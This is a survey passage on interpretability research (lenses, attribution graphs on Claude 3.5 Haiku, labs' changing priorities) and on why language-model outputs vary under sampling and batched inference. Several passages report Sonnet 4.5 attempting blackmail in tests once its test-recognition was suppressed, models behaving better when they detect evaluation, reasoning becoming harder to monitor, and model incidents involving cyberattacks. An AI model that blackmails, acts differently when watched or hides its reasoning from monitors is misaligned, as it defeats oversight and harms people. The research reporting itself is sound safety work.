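Before publication, Anthropic invited several outside researchers to comment, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them was Neel Nanda, who worked on the modular addition network and now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda says he is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and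 that the lens usefully approximates it. His team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different company, so the findings are unlikely to depend on something peculiar to Claude.

Nanda considered another explanation for the swaps. A model might combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city to get Paris in one step, rather than first working out that champagne comes from France and then looking up the capital. If so, swapping France should work no better than swapping Paris in the middle layers. In Anthropic's tests, swapping France worked much better, which counts against this explanation. But the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts Nanda tried in Qwen, so the explanation may be right for some questions.

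Nanda expects the lens to be good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them, with many false positives. One of Anthropic's own experiments shows why confirmation is difficult. In a blackmail test, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was processing the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. That fits the idea that recognizing the test had made the model less likely to attempt blackmail. But removing the direction for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and what a model writes affects what it does next, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

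In the replication on Qwen, which has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, the lens also showed phrases like "what does this mean" at ambiguous sentences. Weakening the directions for these phrases seemed to make the model worse at working out the context, though the evidence is preliminary. If it holds up, a lens can sometimes show what kind of processing a model is about to do, as well as the concepts involved.

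The method has also failed at least once. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Increasing the number of test passages from 30 to 150 made little difference. The cause could be the model's size, its age or a problem with the test, and results from one model are not enough to tell which.

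The lens also works poorly on the early layers of larger models. Gurnee and colleagues found mostly noise in the first third of the network and could not tell whether those layers lacked readable concepts or the lens failed to find them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives good evidence that the lens was at least part of the problem. It changes how the method calculates backward through the network so that fewer errors build up. For the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the revised lens found "basketball" at layer 4, while the original first showed it at layer 20. On the word "Verona", the revised lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the original did not rank it in the top thousand. Removing the directions the revised lens found also reduced accuracy more than removing the original's on nearly all the models tested, so the improved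 readouts are probably closer to what the models use. The smallest models showed no benefit.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a further version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some tokens contribute very noisy rates of change to the average, so this version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They present this as early work. The lens still produces only a ranked list of tokens for each layer, so it can show that "spider" comes before "8" but not how the network gets from one to the other, which requires tracing the connections between them.

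## Tracing the computation behind a single answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead to one token of a model's output. It shows which features were active and, unlike a lens, how much each one raised or lowered the others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's version of the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

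### Building an attribution graph

Superposition often makes the individual neurons in a transformer's non-attention layers hard to interpret, so the researchers train a more readable substitute for them, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It predicts a layer's output from its input, rather than rebuilding an activation as a sparse autoencoder does, so its features replace the layer's calculation.

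In simplified notation, the transcoder computes

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ *x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = Σ *D*ₖₗ *a*ₖ, for all layers *k* up to *l*

*x*ₗ is the input at layer *l*, *a*ₗ is the list of feature values and *ŷ*ₗ is the predicted output. *E* and *D* are tables of trained weights. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The sum in the second line means a feature computed at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. As with a sparse autoencoder, training balances accuracy against a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers label some features, such as "say Austin", by the tokens they make more likely.

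A replacement model is a rough copy of the original model, with the transcoder in place of its neurons. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The copy's top prediction matched the original's about half the time.

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding back the difference between the real output and the transcoder's output at each layer and token. Each of these corrections is called an *error node*. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its influence shows how much of the explanation is missing. The researchers also fix the attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, to those of the original model. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This would happen however badly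 the transcoder worked, so the match isn't evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

With the attention patterns and some scaling factors held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each contribution is the earlier node's activation multiplied by a connection weight. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5, a "Dallas" feature contributes 0.3 and an error node contributes 0.7, the total is 4.5. "Texas" then supplied 44% of the input, and 16% came from the error node, which no one can interpret.

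The full graph is much too large to look at. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behavior the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can still remain.

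Researchers then group related features by hand. In one of Ameisen's prompts, the model has to give the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to different forms of the word "digital". Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers combine the three into one box in the diagram. The team tried several ways to automate the grouping, but none could produce all the groups they needed. The simple diagrams in these papers therefore depend a good deal on the researchers' judgment.

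Finally, because the graph describes the copy, the team has to test it on the original model. They suppress a group of features, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer match the graph automatically and don't help confirm it. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's actual answer as the most important evidence.

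### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has one set of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. In the first set, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The approximate size and the last digit together give 95.

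A rough estimate is enough. If the last digit is right, any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum picks out the answer. Here the estimate is 92, and the closest number ending in 5 is 95. This account has no step for carrying the one, although the model's explanation includes carrying when a user asks how it got the answer.

The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such a step. A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. A single feature that detected a sum of 5 directly from the two digits would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but inactive for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. Both pairs of problems use the same first digits, 1 and 2, and the same second digits, 3 and 4, so the feature's total input over the two problems is the same for each pair. If both correct problems are above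 the threshold, at least one of the wrong ones must be too. The model avoids this problem by first detecting particular combinations of digits and then combining the results.

Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, as expected from the graph. Haiku then answered 98 with high confidence. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Adding 9 + 9 to get 18 would account for the final 8, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, and Haiku answered 91. When they suppressed the "6 plus 9" features instead, the model's probabilities spread over a range of about five numbers.

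The same feature is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a list of scientific references, it is active when the model has to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph contains the addition features from the simple sum, along with features for journals founded around 1960. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 should end at minute 45 because earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The researchers could not explain how the model determines that such a text requires addition, or which numbers to add.

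In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied how individual neurons contribute to arithmetic in several open models. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result in a certain range or with a certain last digit, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. Ameisen and colleagues consider their own findings broadly similar.

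Haiku's method is less haphazard than "bag of heuristics" suggests, because the last digit and a decent estimate are enough to determine the sum. But while the carrying method taught in school works for numbers of any length, a collection of learned ranges and digit pairs should only be reliable for the sizes of number it covers. Someone who knows only that Haiku gets two-digit sums right cannot tell which kind of method it uses, and so cannot tell how far to trust it on longer ones.

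### Hidden steps and planned words

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows two routes to this answer. In the first, the model identifies the state and then its capital, as "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" to produce "Austin". The second is a memorized link that connects Dallas directly to Austin.

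When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave answers that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the model's features for California. When they substituted these for the "Texas" features in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention. The later experiment in which "ant" replaced "spider" was similar, but it did not need a replacement model.

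More surprisingly, Haiku planned a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. A language model writes one token at a time, so it could have waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme, which is what the researchers expected.

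These features also affected the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Changing the planned word had an effect only when the team made the change at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, the team inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. In a poem about boxes of books, for example, the new line described pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

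Researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some planned words, and the graphs can't show which is true.

One of the medical examples is relevant to Queloz and Beckmann's worry that a doctor can't tell whether a model has followed the causes of a disease or matched the wording. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Its graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. Features for that diagnosis had also been active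 before the suppression.

This was a textbook case. For a man with signs of heart failure, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, a sensible way to distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or reached the question some other way.

### Familiar names and invented answers

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it has no record of him. Without the chat format, the same model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Pre-training rewards plausible guesses, and later training has to teach the assistant when not to guess.

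According to the graphs, the assistant's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. The name Michael Jordan activates the suppressing features, so the refusal weakens and the model answers "Basketball". An unfamiliar name, such as Batkin, leaves the refusal in place. To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

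The circuit can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Haiku seems to have answered because it recognized the name, even though it lacked the fact it needed.

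The account is incomplete. Based on the circuit, activating the "unknown name" features should have made the model refuse the question about Jordan, but this was not enough. Other interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. The circuit explains one way a model can invent an answer, and there may well be others.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples above are all successes, and even for these the published account covers only a small fraction of the mechanism. The researchers offer them as proof that such mechanisms exist, but the examples don't show how often Haiku plans its rhymes or recalls facts in two steps. A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture for one prompt, and follow-up tests can take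 longer.

Attention accounts for some of what is missing. The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why, because the attention patterns are copied from the original model. In one case study, Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for "opposite" were essential to the answer, but much of their effect came from changing which tokens the attention heads drew on, and the method holds those patterns fixed.

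Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head calculates a score from the activations at the current token and an earlier one, and a high score means that the head takes more information from the earlier token. Because the score is a kind of product, it splits into contributions from pairs of features. In a simplified example with single numbers, two features at the current token contribute 2 and 1, and two at the earlier token contribute 3 and 1. The score is (2 + 1) × (3 + 1) = 12, which splits into 6, 2, 3 and 1, so one pair accounts for half of it. Researchers can use this split to see why a head took information from a particular token. But they also have far more to read, since a hundred active features at each of two tokens make 10,000 pairs for every head.

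Labeling now depends much less on people. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each one. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a vague description is often enough. A neuron for Colorado would rarely be active in random text, so the description "American places" might score nearly as well as "Colorado".

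The team also ran harder tests. In one, they removed a neuron's strong activations and put back values that a model had predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In another, new passages written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. So automatic labels now work well for many single neurons, at least when those neurons are strongly active, but they don't explain how hundreds of parts combine to produce one answer.

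### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Its post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, says the team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools still made significant errors, with no sign that these would disappear. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, obscuring what the disabled part did. An attribution graph also explains only one token, whereas the behavior that now matters most involves large models that write long chains of thought, use tools and sample thousands of tokens.

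The team's main example of a better approach comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior. The rate of such behavior fell to 0%, largely because the model had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers found a pattern in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They didn't need to know how the model recognizes a test. But with only a partial understanding of the model, it is hard to be sure that the subtraction removed only the recognition and did not itself cause some of the bad behavior.

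DeepMind's team now wants researchers to measure their progress on a practical task and to try the simplest methods first. The team does not claim that complete reverse-engineering is impossible or should stop. It also credits sparse autoencoders with revealing things nobody was looking for, including words the model had planned and features for familiar names. These are some of the best results from Haiku, so the post gives better reasons to drop completeness as a goal than to stop drawing the graphs.

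A year later, Anthropic's team made a similar change. Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Haiku, explained it in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He describes the old aim as fully understanding a network by breaking it into interpretable parts and working out how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

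Monitors need to use models' activations as written reasoning becomes less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also wants to know what led its models to act as they did in incidents that include cyberattacks on real systems. Tools that translate activations into text have been more tractable than full circuits and now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

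### The case for continuing

Some researchers think this is a mistake. In the discussion under DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest practical steps.

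*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that methods aimed at understanding take a lot of resources, and that if they have to compete on practical tasks with methods that skip the understanding, only the work that scores well will survive. DeepMind's comparison of autoencoders with linear probes shows how this can happen. But researchers who never have to pass a practical test can go wrong for years without noticing, and DeepMind's team says it learned little from its first months of improving autoencoders' error scores. I wouldn't expect practical tests to do much harm if some of them reward finding something unexpected.

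OpenAI has tried changing the network itself to make it easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still perform the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

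One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer produces one signal that a quotation mark is present and another for whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark. This small circuit could do the task on its own, and the rest of the network failed without it. This explanation comes close to the standard of the modular addition work, in a model trained on real code.

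A sparse model needs far more computing power than an ordinary one of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to DeepMind's post, there is no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for leading models. Sparse models may be more useful for showing what a complete explanation looks like than for replacing commercial systems.

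Cammarata argues more optimistically in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks were never as tangled as researchers thought. Based on preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function in each direction of their activity, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. On this view, many neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings developed by extending one meaning step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

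This contradicts Elhage and colleagues' observation that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Cammarata presents the claim as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job. Cammarata and Tigges both work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. But there is some support from elsewhere in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship program. Shone and Dunlap used single neurons from open models to detect harmful text. These generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering a model's behavior, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

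If neurons are this readable, researchers could draw attribution graphs with the model's own parts. Ameisen and colleagues note that the later steps of their method also work with neurons. Such a graph would need no transcoder, and so no error nodes to account for what the transcoder misses. It might also be smaller than the number of neurons suggests. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers, which hold most of its neurons, the loss rose by only 2.9%. The remaining 7.8% is still a very large number of activations for a single token, and researchers would have to work out how they combine.

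## Why the same prompt can give different outputs

An attribution graph traces how a network arrives at its scores for the next token. Another program turns those scores into text, usually by making a random choice at each token. Asking the same question twice therefore tends to produce different answers, even though the weights have not changed. Answers can still vary after a developer turns off the random choice, because of how computers round numbers when they add.

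### From scores to a random choice

The program first converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, which developers normally leave at 1 during pre-training and can change when the model is in use.

Suppose there are three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The first token's probability is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. The table gives the other two probabilities.

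| Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

At a given temperature, the relative likelihood of two tokens depends only on the difference between their scores. A token that scores one point higher than another is e^(1/*T*) times as likely, which is 7.4 times at a temperature of 0.5, 2.7 times at 1 and 1.6 times at 2. The temperature never changes which token is most likely. The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero, and at that setting the software takes the token with the highest score. Researchers call this greedy decoding.

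At any other temperature, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. In the example with a temperature of 1, the program selects the first token if the number is below 0.67, the second if it is from 0.67 to 0.91, and the third if it is higher.

A formula produces these numbers from a starting number, called the seed, so they are not truly random. A simple formula might multiply the previous number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. A seed of 1 then gives 8, 11, 10, 5, and a seed of 2 gives 13, 4, 7, 6. Real generators are much more elaborate, but the same seed always gives the same sequence.

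A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and most of them make no sense at any given point in a text. Each of these has a tiny probability, but if their total is 1% at each step, an answer of 500 tokens has a 99% chance of including at least one. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, is a common way to exclude them. According to AWS's *Request and Response*, the program adds up the probabilities in decreasing order and cuts off the list when the total reaches a chosen value *p*.

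With *p* at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the first two tokens in the example have a combined probability of 0.91, so the program drops the third and rescales the others to 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 2, the first two total only about 0.8, so the program keeps all three. A simpler method, top-k sampling, always keeps the same number of tokens, however many good candidates the model has.

### Why designers want variety

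Greedy decoding would avoid this variation, but it often produces dull text, and weaker models can get stuck repeating a phrase. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes penalties that developers can use to reduce repetition by lowering a token's score each time it appears. Users who want ideas for a story or a company name also expect a second attempt to differ from the first. In an older guide for developers, Anthropic recommends a temperature close to 0 for analytical and multiple-choice questions and close to 1 for creative work.

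Training also requires varied outputs. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method compares the reward for each answer in a group with the group's average. If the answers were all identical, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from them.

Some companies no longer let developers choose the sampling settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only temperature allowed for that earlier model, so developers cannot use greedy decoding.

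### How one token changes the rest

Each chosen token becomes part of the network's input, so once two runs differ by one token, the scores for every later token can differ too.

Even a model that strongly favors one token at each step will rarely write the same page twice, because small chances of a difference accumulate quickly. Suppose that at every step one token has a probability of 95% and another has 5%. Two independent runs then produce the same token at a given step with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. The chance that they produce the same 100 tokens in a row is 0.905^100, about 1 in 20,000.

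Some token differences change the content more than others. If two runs produce different synonyms, the answers may still make the same points. But if one answer begins with "Yes" and the other with "No", the rest of each will usually support its opening word.

### Seeds in image generators

An image generator that works by removing noise begins by drawing a random number for every value in its starting picture. In the simplest systems, everything afterwards is a fixed calculation, which is why Kamb and Ganguli could compare their formula with trained networks picture by picture.

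A user who fixes the seed gets the same starting noise each time. If the model, description, image size and settings also stay the same, the picture should be identical or look identical. Artists use this to test changes to the description. If they keep the seed and replace "red coat" with "blue coat", the layout often stays mostly the same, because the noise strongly influences the rough shapes that form in the early rounds. With a new seed, they couldn't tell which changes came from the word and which from the noise.

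Seed numbers are arbitrary, so seeds 42 and 43 give unrelated noise. A seed that produced a good portrait in one model is no more likely than any other to produce one in a different model.

Several things can still change the picture when the seed is fixed. Some methods add new random noise in every round, so the program also has to draw those random numbers in the same order. PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, produces different random numbers from the same seed on an ordinary processor than on a graphics processor (GPU). A company may replace the model behind its service. Some services also have a language model rewrite the user's description first, and the rewrite may differ between requests.

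Small rounding errors usually matter less for these generators than for language models, because a slightly different number tends to give a slightly different shade. In text, a small change in a score either leaves the chosen token the same or replaces it with another.

### Why the order of addition matters

The same prompt often gives different text even with greedy decoding, which in theory should be deterministic. Anthropic's older guide warns developers that even a temperature of 0 is not fully deterministic.

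The underlying cause is that computers store most numbers with a limited count of significant digits, a system called floating point. In the programming language Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros, and Python keeps only about 16 digits. Adding 0.1 to 1e20 therefore changes nothing, and subtracting 1e20 leaves zero. In the second version, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 is added to zero.

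Language models usually run in a much coarser format, BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the result rounds back to 1, and it rounds back to 1 again after adding 0.0027.

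A change this small matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the same model answered the same question on two differently configured systems. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding selected a different word and the two answers diverged from there.

### Why parallel threads are not the full explanation

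Because of rounding, the order of addition can affect the result. People often attribute changes in that order to a GPU's many cores working in parallel. If each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order would depend on which cores finished first. Yuan and colleagues also give this explanation.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes their passage and shows why it is incomplete. Some GPU programs add results in the order they arrive, but a language model's forward pass normally uses none of these programs. In one test, a GPU multiplied the same two large tables of random numbers 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests, its forward pass will also give the same results.

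But a server almost never receives the same set of requests twice. To save time, it processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the GPU adds. Each neuron's total is a sum of thousands of products. A large batch contains enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can calculate whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the program may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial totals.

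If a single core adds the three numbers from the earlier example (1, 0.0016 and 0.0027) from left to right, it gets 1. If one core takes the 1 and another adds the two small numbers, the combined total is 1.0078. Real GPU programs usually keep their running totals in a more precise format, so the differences are smaller, but they can arise in every layer.

The server's load therefore affects the batch size, which affects the order of the additions, which slightly changes the scores. Other users' requests affect an answer in this way, but none of their text leaks into it. Thinking Machines Lab expects the same effect on processors other than GPUs.

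Batch size is the main cause, but two other things can also change how the additions are grouped. A server may process a long prompt in one piece or several, depending on its load. It may also reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much the output of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, varies for the same prompt. At a temperature of zero, the team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

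All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the mention of Feynman's birthplace. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both phrases are correct, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. This split produced only two groups, so nearly all of the 80 versions must have come from later near-ties.

The team then replaced the GPU programs with *batch-invariant* ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size, and this time all 1,000 texts matched.

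For most of the network's operations, the simplest way to keep the additions in the same groups is to divide up the work the same way for every batch. Attention is harder because a long text makes the sums very long, and the GPU has to split them to stay fast. If the server splits 1,000 entries into four equal pieces, the boundaries fall at 250, 500 and 750, but if it chooses two pieces under a different load, the only boundary is at 500. The team instead fixed the size of a piece at, for example, 256 entries. The 1,000 entries then always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the groups stay the same.

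The drawback is that the model runs more slowly. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the usual software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention program cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the usual software. The team had not put much work into making the code fast.

In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington ran 350 requests one at a time on a model with 8 billion weights, then repeated them on a busy server. The two versions of an answer usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most differed again almost immediately. Comparing tokens by position probably overstates how much the content changed, since one extra word shifts every later token.

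### How much the results vary

Whether such differences matter depends on the task. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues tested the popular serving program SGLang on 1,319 school math problems. They sent the problems 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once, always with greedy decoding. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. The overall accuracy of both models hardly changed.

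The situation is different for harder problems that need long reasoning. In the 2025 NeurIPS conference paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on math and programming. They used 12 system configurations, combining two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

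One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations, and its answer length had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of the two models that did not write long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. Yuan and colleagues found that the reasoning model's two most likely next tokens were often very close in probability. It also writes much more, so it has more chances to reach such a near-tie.

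The 9 points represent only about three answers, since AIME 2024 has 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 math problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point. Still, researchers sometimes report gains of a few points on AIME after running each problem once, and switching GPUs could change the score by that much without any improvement in the model.

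More precise numbers made the outputs much more consistent. In the BF16 format, more than 90% of the same model's answers to the 500 problems differed between configurations at some point. In FP32, which uses twice as many bits, only 2.2% did. Finer rounding makes an error less likely to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, but the order of the additions can still vary.

FP32 also doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues developed a compromise that stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%. For evaluations, they recommend running a model several times with random sampling and reporting the average and the spread, or using FP32 if researchers can do only one greedy run.

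### The present state of deterministic serving

Since the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, have added deterministic modes. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its version as a beta feature and lists the models its developers have tested. The mode also works with random sampling, as in an example with a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed. Identical scores and identical random numbers always select the same token, so developers can reproduce an answer exactly and change the seed when they want a new one.

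These modes work better for some models than for others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues at Duke University, 2026) compared the complete lists of next-token scores under different conditions, such as a different batch size or a prompt processed in pieces. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from vLLM's deterministic mode matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, all four versions of the two programs' deterministic modes had mismatches in every category. Mismatched scores often leave the chosen token unchanged, so users would see fewer differences than these tests detected.

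Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, which passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models. They used automated proof tools to show that its output does not depend on how it schedules requests or stores intermediate results. The proof assumes that some parts work correctly, including the program that translates the code for the GPU. The engine generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode, but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both programs.

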